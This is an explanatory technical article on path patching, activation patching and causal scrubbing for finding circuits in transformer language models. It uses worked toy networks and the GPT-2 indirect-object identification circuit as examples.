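# Path patching and what claims about paths in transformer circuits assert

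## Transformers as graphs, and how patching tests them

Path patching is a technique for finding which paths through a neural network a given behaviour depends on. An experimenter runs the network on one input, feeds values from a different input into some of the paths, and measures how much the output changes. If the output hardly changes, that is evidence that those paths do not matter for the behaviour on the inputs tested. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, and has so far been used mainly on transformer language models.

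### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

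The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which also encodes the token's position. From then on each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The old vector passes around the layer and into that addition by a skip connection, which lets the output of an early layer reach a late one without going through anything in between. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

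$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, Attn the attention layer and MLP a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron.

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and it sums their outputs. Only the heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at the same or an earlier position gives a score, and a softmax over these scores gives attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds it to the stream at the query's position. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values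 and the output matrix determine what the head passes on. An MLP works on one position at a time. It uses one matrix to map the vector to a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and uses another matrix to map the result back to the original size. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits.

Before each component reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and the scale depends on the whole vector. Contributions to the logits therefore add up exactly only if one holds that scale fixed. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that holding it fixed was a fair approximation in Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, because patching a single component changed the final scale only slightly.

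### The model as a graph

Because each component's input is a sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, one can draw the model as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows with no loops. The nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the final output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the stream. Some researchers draw a finer graph, with a separate node for each head at each token position.

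These graphs are dense. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has only 12 layers of 12 heads, but *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automated circuit search, reports roughly 32,000 edges for it. That figure treats each head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. With one input per head, the count is about 11,600. A model with more parameters can also have fewer edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports about 10,000 edges for the open model Pythia-1b and 81,000 for Pythia-410m, which has fewer parameters but more layers and heads.

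A path is one route from the input to the output through a chain of components and skip connections. Elhage and colleagues showed that in a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, the logits expand into a sum with one term per path. One term is for the path straight from embedding to unembedding, and each head adds a term for the path through it. The attention weights in a head's term still depend on the input. In deeper models, the output of one head also enters the queries and keys of later heads, so the logits no longer expand into such a simple sum, and researchers use experiments instead.

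### Activation patching on one sentence

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task, called indirect object identification, because it has a simple rule, which is to output the name that is not repeated. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

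This sentence is the reference input, the one on which we want to explain the model's behaviour (many papers call it the clean input). The counterfactual input, often called the corrupted input, is the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Each name is a single token, so the positions in the two inputs line up. The grammar is the same, but no name repeats and no single answer is right. Activation patching then works as follows.

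1. Run the model on the reference input and note the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and save the output of every component.
3. Run it on the reference input again, but at one chosen component, say a head in layer 9, discard the output and put the saved one in its place. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream.
4. Compare the logit difference of this patched run with that of the first.

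The first two runs can be reused for every component, and repeating the third for each of the 144 heads shows how patching each one affects the output. A large drop means that the preference for "Mary" depended on something in the head's output that changing the names removed.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. Both sentences call for a name at the end, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" writes nearly the same output in both runs, and patching it has almost no effect. Using the logit difference narrows the measurement further, since a component that raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally leaves it unchanged. Another reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability is that components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference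 are roughly additive. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Overwriting a head's output alters the input of everything that reads it. Suppose that A feeds B directly and also feeds C, which in turn feeds B. Patching A gives its total effect on B, and cannot separate the two routes. Edge patching can. The input $x$ to B is a sum (before normalisation), so an experimenter can replace it with

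$$x - A(\text{reference}) + A(\text{counterfactual})$$

and leave what C receives alone. The two measurements can come apart badly: Lieberum and colleagues found a head in layer 24 of Chinchilla with a large total effect on the answer, most of which ran through later heads. Usage is loose here. Heimersheim and Nanda, and Barez and colleagues too, give the name path patching to this operation on a single edge; in the wider sense, path patching acts on whole routes from input to output.

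### What to put in, and in which direction

A value from another input is only one possible replacement for a component's output. Replacing an output to remove the information it carries is called ablation, and the simplest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant.

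Mean ablation substitutes that average, taken over some set of inputs. It removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every sentence of the original kind repeats a name, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

A third option is to add noise. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens in factual prompts, with three times the standard deviation of embeddings in ordinary text. They then restored single internal vectors from the undisturbed run. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% without noise. With noise, restoring the most effective vector at the subject's last token brought that average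 back up to 19.5%. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in related tokens instead, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", because the result is still an ordinary input for the model.

The experiment by Meng and colleagues also ran in the opposite direction from the four steps above. One can put counterfactual values into a reference run and look for what breaks the behaviour, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Or one can put reference values into a counterfactual run and look for what restores it, which they call denoising. For the second direction Zhang and Nanda scale the logit difference (LD) as

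$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{reference}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}},$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. If component C produces the behaviour only when A and B both have their reference values, putting a counterfactual value into either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only A in a counterfactual run has no effect, because B still has the wrong value. If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one of them brings it back, while noising only one has no effect.

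Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about paths with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring the behaviour back, since the head then passes the right value to the neuron. Keeping the behaviour while corrupting everything else requires leaving intact both of those connections and the one from the head to the neuron. Denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the mechanism, while noising everything else identifies the whole mechanism. Path patching tests of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues formalised use noising, with the counterfactual input sent along the paths that are supposed not to matter.

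### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit, in the definition of Wang and colleagues, is a subgraph of the model responsible for some behaviour. The usual test keeps the circuit and replaces the rest. In the version that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes, edges inside the circuit respond to the current input, and every other edge stays fixed at its value on the counterfactual input. Faithfulness is how closely the output of such a run reproduces that of the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses mean ablation, defines it for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

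$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]},$$

where $m$ is a performance measure such as the logit difference and $\emptyset$ stands for the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. Nothing in the formula keeps the score below 1, however, and a circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer can exceed it.

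Another way to compare the two outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ that of the patched run,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree on every token, and it grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), favoured it partly because it applies to any next-token task, without requiring a right and a wrong answer to be specified. Its drawback is that it also responds to changes outside the question being studied. For example, a patch that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount doesn't change their logit difference, but it does change the KL divergence.

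### Locating and explaining

A high faithfulness score supports a claim about where a behaviour happens. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, and explicitly leaves aside what those parts compute. A head that matters for predicting "Mary" might copy the name, suppress "John", or point a later head to the right position, and the drop in logit difference could be the same in all three cases.

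Lieberum and colleagues were more successful at locating components in Chinchilla than at explaining them. They studied how the model picks the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) whose direct effects recover almost all of the model's performance when patched in together. Their best explanation of the heads that select the letter was that these heads identify the "Nth item in an enumeration", but this held only partially when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random letters.

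### Where the method came from

The idea of measuring an effect through an intermediary comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediaries. Given "The nurse said that", their model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one component, they kept the original sentence and set only that component to the value it takes on the altered one. This procedure is activation patching in the noising direction, and statisticians call the effect it measures the natural indirect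 effect. On a set of pronoun sentences, intervening on the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

Vig and colleagues could measure how much of an effect passed through a component but not where it went next. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to trace those onward routes. They patched the output of one sender head only along its direct routes to chosen receivers, which could be the queries, keys or values of later heads or the final output. They used this method to trace the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentence backwards from the logits. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method from senders and receivers to any set of complete paths from input to output, in any computational graph. They rewrote the model as a treeified graph, in which every path has its own copy of the input. They equated the result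 of patching these paths with the path-specific effect that Judea Pearl had defined for causal models.

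## What a claim about a set of paths says

A claim that certain paths carry a behaviour can be tested only if it specifies what to patch, on which inputs, and how to measure the change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore write a hypothesis as a tuple $(\mathcal{G}, \delta, P, D)$. Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the model drawn as a computational graph, $P$ is the set of paths through it that the hypothesis lists as important, and $D$ is a joint distribution over pairs of a reference input $x_r$ and a counterfactual input $x_c$. The function $\delta$ measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance by the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two distributions. The hypothesis is that, on pairs drawn from $D$, the output stays the same when every path outside $P$ receives $x_c$ and the paths in $P$ keep $x_r$.

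### The treeified graph

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the test on a network with two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a skip connection around each:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with 1 as the reference input and 2 as the counterfactual input. On input 1, $f_0$ outputs 2, $f_1$ receives $2 + 1 = 3$ and outputs 9, and the network outputs $9 + 2 + 1 = 12$. On input 2, the same steps give $36 + 4 + 2 = 42$.

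The input can reach the output along both skip connections, through $f_0$ only, through $f_1$ only, or through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. Suppose we hypothesize that all of these paths are important except $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to$ output. In the graph as it stands, we can't change the input on that path alone, because $f_1$ and the final sum both use the same output of $f_0$.

Treeifying the graph removes this sharing. Wherever several parts of the graph read the same intermediate result, one copies everything that produced the result, all the way back to the input, so that each reader has a copy of its own. Here $f_1$ and the final sum both read $f_0(x) + x$, so each gets its own copy of that sum. Within each copy, $f_0$ and the skip connection both read $x$, so each of them gets its own $x$. The order of copying makes no difference. The finished tree has exactly one copy of the input for every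 path, and it computes

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

With the same value in all four places, $G_T$ equals $G$. The path under test corresponds to $x_3$. Setting $x_3 = 2$ and the rest to 1 gives $(4 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 28$. For a network with $N$ paths $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the patched output is

$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_1, \dots, x_N), \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if } p_i \in P \\ x_c & \text{if } p_i \notin P. \end{cases}$$

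Since $N$ grows exponentially with depth, software for large models computes repeated terms once and reuses them.

### Scoring the hypothesis

The hypothesis predicted an output of 12 and the patched network gave 28, so the unexplained effect on this pair is 16. Averaged over the distribution of pairs, this becomes the average unexplained effect,

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\left[\delta(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))\right].$$

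Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the AUE with the average total effect (ATE), the effect of changing the whole input. The ATE is the mean of $\delta(G(x_r), G(x_c))$ over the same pairs, which in the example is $42 - 12 = 30$. The proportion explained is $1 - \mathrm{AUE}/\mathrm{ATE}$, here $1 - 16/30$, or 47%.

Strictly speaking, the hypothesis is true only if the unexplained effect is zero on every pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this standard too demanding for modern networks, because meeting it requires either shrinking $D$ a great deal or listing nearly everything as important. They treat an average unexplained effect above zero as a sign that the hypothesis misses part of the behaviour, and say the tolerable amount depends on the application.

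The percentage means little without the size of $P$. A hypothesis that lists all paths as important scores 100% by definition and rules nothing out, while one that lists none scores 0%. The percentage also depends on $\delta$. Squaring the differences in the example changes the ratio to $256/900$ and raises the proportion explained from 47% to 72%, although the network, paths and inputs are the same.

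### Claims about nodes, edges and paths

Patching different parts of the same network, again with 1 as the reference input and 2 as the counterfactual, gives the following results.

| What receives the counterfactual value | Patched output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node $f_0$, for all its readers | $(4+1)^2 + 4 + 1 = 30$ | 18 | 40% |
| The edge from $f_0$ to the final sum | $9 + 4 + 1 = 14$ | 2 | 93% |
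| The edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ | $(4+1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 28$ | 16 | 47% |
| The node $f_1$ | $36 + 2 + 1 = 39$ | 27 | 10% |

Patching the node $f_0$ changes both the path through $f_1$ and the direct path to the output. Someone who knew only the figure of 18 could not tell that nearly all of it came through $f_1$.

In a network this small, each path has an edge that no other path uses, so a claim about edges can be as precise as a claim about paths. This is no longer true if we add a third layer, $f_2(w) = w$, that reads the old output and adds its result to it. The reference output becomes $12 + 12 = 24$. Consider the path through $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ in turn. Patching the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ gives 56, because the altered output of $f_1$ reaches the final sum both directly and through $f_2$. Patching the edge from $f_1$ to $f_2$ gives 51, because $f_1$ then transmits the counterfactual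 input from both of its sources. Patching only the path gives $28 + 12 = 40$. No choice of edges changes only that path, but one can restate any claim about nodes or edges as a claim about all the paths that run through them.

Published work by Barez and colleagues and others also uses the name path patching for work on single edges. A table of single-edge scores reports many separate experiments, each with the rest of the model undisturbed. These experiments do not test whether a set of edges is unimportant when all of them change together.

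### The inputs are part of the claim

In the example network, keeping 1 as the reference input and changing the counterfactual leads to quite different conclusions about the same path.

| Counterfactual input | Output if the whole input changes | Output if only $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ changes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 28 | 47% |
| −1 | 6 | 4 | −33% |
| −2 | 30 | 12 | 100% |

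With −2 as the counterfactual, $f_0$ sends −4, so $f_1$ receives −3 instead of 3. Squaring removes the difference, so the hypothesis that this path is unimportant passes perfectly. With −1 as the counterfactual, patching the path changes the output by 8, while changing the whole input changes it by 6. The proportion explained can therefore fall below zero.

If $D$ gives the three pairs equal weight, the average unexplained effect is 8 and the average total effect is 18, so the proportion explained is 56%. The mean of the three percentages is 38%. Because the score is a ratio of averages, pairs with a large total effect get more weight in it.

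As in activation patching, the choice of $x_c$ determines what information the hypothesis has to account for. In one experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue the phrase "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, and asked which heads use the number. They suspected that two heads, 5.6 and 6.1 (head 6 of layer 5 and head 1 of layer 6), only help to recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Normally the model gives an 88.1% probability to continuing with another number. Corrupting a head's input with noise lowered this to 82.5% for 5.6 and 83.9% for 6.1, but feeding in a different number left it at 88.0% and 88.3%. Every counterfactual input in their path-patching test contained a number, so the claim does not cover heads that only help to recognise numbers.

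### The available paths depend on how the graph is written

One can draw the same computation as many different graphs, and a hypothesis can mention only the paths in its graph. If a single node represents all of $G$, the graph has only one path, so there is nothing to localise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept any rewriting that leaves the output unchanged on every input. For example, they split attention layers into heads, and they split the input by token position so that a hypothesis can single out some tokens. They also describe splitting an activation into its projection onto a chosen subspace and a remainder, to test each part separately. Another rewriting splits an activation into its mean and its deviation from the mean. The mean is the same on every input, so patching it has no effect, and the experimenter can test whether the deviation matters.

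Not every rewriting of a network produces parts that are meaningful by themselves. In the running example, $f_0(x) = 2x$ equals $5x - 3x$, so we can replace $f_0$ with two nodes that compute $5x$ and $-3x$. Patching only the path through the $5x$ node and then $f_1$ gives $(10 - 3 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 67$. The unexplained effect of 55 is almost twice the effect of changing the whole input, and it comes from a path that exists only because we wrote $2x$ as $5x - 3x$. A path's score is thus a fact about the network under a particular decomposition. Heads and layers are better candidates for parts than $5x$ and $-3x$ because they correspond to the model's actual architecture, but this reason for preferring them does not come from the patching test.

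### One counterfactual input for all unimportant paths

When a hypothesis lists many paths as unimportant, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the same counterfactual input to all of them rather than drawing a new one for each. Their reasons for this choice are relevant to what "unimportant" means.

Reusing the same counterfactual input keeps the conclusion about $f_0$ the same when the graph is rewritten to split $f_0$ into nodes computing $5x$ and $-3x$. If $f_0$ is unimportant, those two nodes together should be unimportant too. When both receive 2 as the counterfactual input, they send a total of $10 - 6 = 4$, which is what $f_0$ would have sent. If the $5x$ node received 2 and the $-3x$ node received 0, they would send 10, and the conclusion about $f_0$ would depend on whether it had been split.

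Networks also tend to spread a task across several components whose contributions add up. Suppose three nodes compute the same function $f$ and a later node takes their mean. If all three get the same counterfactual input $x_c$, the mean is $f(x_c)$, which the later node could receive in normal operation. If each gets a different counterfactual input, the mean combines three unrelated values. It may then be unlike anything the network produces on real data and can have odd effects downstream.

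The remaining reason concerns paths that cancel. If $f_0(x) = -x$ on all the inputs in the dataset, then $f_0(x) + x$ is always zero there. Patching either term alone changes the sum, so each path fails a test of unimportance. Patching both with the same $x_c$ gives zero again. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want the pair to count as unimportant, for example because $f_0$ may have learned to erase information that is useless on this data. One could disagree, since a researcher who wants an inventory of everything active in the network would want it to include a component that erases information. Their definition applies "unimportant" to a set of paths jointly, so individual paths in an unimportant set may still be active.

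### Errors that cancel on average

An average can be small because the errors are small everywhere, or because they are large but rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking separately at inputs with a large unexplained effect, since the model may handle them by a different mechanism. If rare failures are a concern, they suggest using the maximum instead of the average.

A worse problem arises if one averages before measuring the difference. Researchers often care about the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. One way to use it is to include the loss and the correct label $y_r$ in the graph, always treat the label as important, and let $\delta$ be the absolute difference in loss on each pair. Paths that only move probability among wrong answers then drop out, which may leave a sparser set to explain. Another way is to compare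 two average losses:

$$\left|\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(G_H(x_r, x_c), y_r)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(G(x_r), y_r)\right] \,\right|.$$

Averaging over a dataset is a legitimate way to remove effects that the researcher isn't studying. Suppose the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger, and the researcher wants to find where the model stores facts about animals. The model will also favour common words and recent words. If the dataset also contains each question with "smaller" in place of "bigger", and with the animals in both orders, those preferences help the correct answer as often as they hurt it, so they cancel out in the average.

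The same arithmetic can make a false hypothesis look correct. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, gives an example with two input bits. The correct label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and all four inputs are equally common. The model outputs the first bit, so its average error is 0.5. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. Replacing the first bit at random corrects the model's answer on some inputs and spoils it on others, and the average error stays at 0.5. The hypothesis therefore seems to explain everything when only average errors are compared. If each patched output is compared with the original output instead, the hypothesis explains nothing, because the two differ half the time, as often as when the whole input is replaced at random.

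The model in that example does no better than chance, but the post gives another example in which the model does better. The task is to add up a list of digits whose last element is either 1 or −1, and the model always answers 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last element is irrelevant. Swapping that element at random leaves the error at 2 in half of the cases, removes it in a quarter and doubles it to 4 in a quarter. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels. Both examples depend on the model making errors that the patch can repair, and according to the post, the problem is likely mostly where a model performs poorly on the task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that the faithfulness score Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit has the same weakness, because it is also a difference of averages.

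Measuring each pair separately avoids the cancellation but not every distortion. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 99%, changing the whole input cuts this to 0.01%, and a patched run gives 25%, no better than guessing. Measured in loss, the hypothesis behind the patched run scores 85%, because a confident wrong answer has a much higher loss than a guess. For such cases, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend a different denominator, such as the loss from a uniform guess, which would give the hypothesis a score of 0%.

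### Sufficient paths and complete ones

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a case in which identical components determine a behaviour by majority vote. If there are five components, a hypothesis that lists three of them as important has an average unexplained effect of zero, because those three agree and outvote the other two whatever input the two receive. A hypothesis that lists all five also has an average unexplained effect of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the shorter list by default, even though all five components have the same role.

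A low score therefore shows that the listed paths are sufficient to carry the behaviour on these inputs, but not that the list is complete. Testing the voters one at a time is even less informative here, since patching any single voter changes nothing and would suggest that none of them matters. The cancelling paths above are the reverse case, in which each path looks important alone but the pair does not.

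Exact voting is rare in a trained network, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think an approximate version is realistic. Several correlated heuristics may feed a function that levels off at both ends, such as a sigmoid. A group with most of the weight will usually agree strongly enough to push the function to one end, where the rest make almost no difference. A list of only that group therefore scores close to the full list, and looks better because it is shorter.

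### Adding a claim about what a node represents

A path claim does not specify what information a path carries. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where path patching in this general form originated, also published *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post which tests hypotheses that do specify this. Each hypothesis consists of a graph of the model, a second, simpler graph called the interpretation, and a correspondence that assigns each interpretation node to a model node.

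In the post's example, the input is three numbers with a label. Under the interpretation, node A of the model represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is, while the third number and node C don't matter. This interpretation permits two kinds of replacement on the treeified graph. As in path patching, anything unimportant may take its value from any other input. An important node may also take its value from any input on which the interpretation gives that node the same value. For instance, while the model runs on (5, 6, 7), A may take its value from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.

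Causal scrubbing makes, in a single run, as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output to the input. For each important node, it picks a random input that gives the node the same interpreted value. Unimportant nodes feeding the same component share one random input. The method then compares the average loss over many runs with the model's normal loss. Path patching is the special case in which the hypothesis does not specify which inputs are equivalent at a node, and each run needs only two inputs.

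In the two-layer example, two hypotheses could both list all four paths as important but differ about whether $f_1$ represents the size of $x$ regardless of sign or only whether $x$ is positive. Path patching would score both at 100%. The size hypothesis permits replacing the output of $f_1$ on 1 with its output on −1, which is also 9, and the network still outputs 12. The sign hypothesis permits replacing it with the output of $f_1$ on 2, which is 36, and the network then outputs 39. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject the sign hypothesis, while path patching has nothing to test because all the paths are listed as important.

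More specific claims are easier to refute. Redwood Research tested a three-part hypothesis about a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first part specified which three heads send the important information to the output and what each one checks. The other two parts described where those heads get their information. Testing the first part with just one of the others recovered 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending on which was added, but testing all three together recovered 72%. The test of the full hypothesis mixed up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

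Redwood Research had trouble saying what these percentages mean. In a comment some months later, one of the researchers regretted having thought the meaning was clear. A score of 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation, but at 20% or 50% the researcher could not tell a partly correct explanation from a useless one. The researcher proposed testing whether an explanation helps with some further task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also say they have not connected the average unexplained effect to any such use, so the same doubt applies to the proportion explained in path patching.

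False hypotheses can pass causal scrubbing too. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show which one a node represents. Some models also contain components that suppress a heuristic where it does not apply. On inputs where the heuristic does apply, these components only reduce performance. A hypothesis that omits them makes the scrubbed model perform better than it should, which can hide the performance lost through other omissions.

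*Practical Pitfalls* also reports a case in which causal scrubbing ranked hypotheses well. The researchers built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested all 24 hypotheses about the order. Correct ones had a loss near zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. However, the method could not test the computation within a single node of the interpretation, so a hypothesis that part of the model sorts a list is equally compatible with any sorting algorithm.

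### Predicting how the output changes

Path patching and causal scrubbing both predict that the output will stay the same or nearly the same. Causal abstraction, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop it in *Causal Abstraction* (2025), predicts how the output will change when something important is altered. It relates a network to a simpler algorithm through an alignment. The alignment matches each variable of the algorithm with a group of network variables and translates the group's values into values of that variable. Network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a discard group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

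In their worked example, an algorithm takes two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does. It checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. On (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the answers are "yes" and "no", so the output is False. On (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first answer is "no". If that "no" replaces the first answer in the run on the first set of shapes, both answers are "no" and the output becomes True.

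Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network in which four neurons of the first hidden layer correspond to the first answer and four others to the second. If the alignment is right, giving the first four neurons the values they take on the second set of shapes must change the network's output from False to True. They call this operation an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with the result predicted in advance. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ combinations of a base input with one source input and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ with two. The network matched the algorithm on every intervention. For trained networks, where the match is rarely perfect, they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

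Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing makes a weaker comparison, because it uses the interpretation only to choose which inputs to swap. It never changes a variable in the interpretation to check whether the model's behavior changes to match.

They also describe path patching in their own terms, as a recursive interchange intervention, in which the value put into a node comes from a run that was itself patched. The steps for Wang and colleagues' sender-and-receiver version are as follows.

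1. Run the model on the reference input, but set the sender to its counterfactual value and hold a chosen set of other components at their reference values. Record what the receiver outputs.
2. Run the model on the reference input again, changing only the receiver, which takes the recorded value.

With $f_0$ as sender and $f_1$ as receiver in the two-layer network, the first run records $(4 + 1)^2 = 25$, and the second outputs $25 + 2 + 1 = 28$, the same value as the treeified graph. When other components lie between sender and receiver, the result depends on which of them are held fixed. In the three-layer network, with $f_0$ as sender and $f_2$ as receiver, holding $f_1$ fixed isolates the direct connection and gives 26. Leaving $f_1$ free gives 42, because $f_2$ then also receives the change that $f_0$ causes in $f_1$. Longer paths require more nested runs. To patch only $x \to f_0 \to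 f_1 \to f_2$, we record 25 at $f_1$, use it to record 28 at $f_2$, and then obtain $28 + 12 = 40$.

### What a path claim leaves open

A path claim does not extend to inputs outside $D$. Paths can be unimportant on the dataset because they carry almost nothing or because they cancel, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that this may not be true on a wider range of inputs. If $f_0(x) = -x$ only for the tested inputs, the pair of paths that looked unimportant may determine the output on others. Even within $D$, researchers estimate the average from a sample, which can miss rare inputs with a large unexplained effect. Proving a correct hypothesis by path patching alone would require testing every possible input.

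When one set of paths has a passing score, other sets may pass too. For example, with five identical voters, all ten possible sets of three do equally well.

The claim also leaves open what the paths compute. If the squaring function in the example were replaced with a lookup table that returns the same values, every score in this section would stay the same. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to draw a finer graph that splits $f_1$ into smaller parts, or examine how $f_1$ works in some other way.

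## Tracing routes one at a time: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues chose which paths to test as they worked backward from the logits of GPT-2 small. They looked first for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names in the sentence. At each step they patched one sender head at a time and measured how much the preference for "Mary" over "John" fell.

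### Four forward passes

The reference input repeats a name, and the counterfactual input has three unrelated names. The receiver is either the final state of the residual stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and save all activations.
2. Run it on the reference input and save all activations.
3. Run it on the reference input again, with the sender set to its counterfactual output and every other head frozen at its reference output. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Save the value that the receiver would take.
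4. Run it on the reference input once more, changing only the receiver, which takes the saved value. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Freezing the heads in the third pass stops the change from reaching the receiver through another head. The fourth pass doesn't freeze them, so the score includes the effect of every path from the receiver to the logits.

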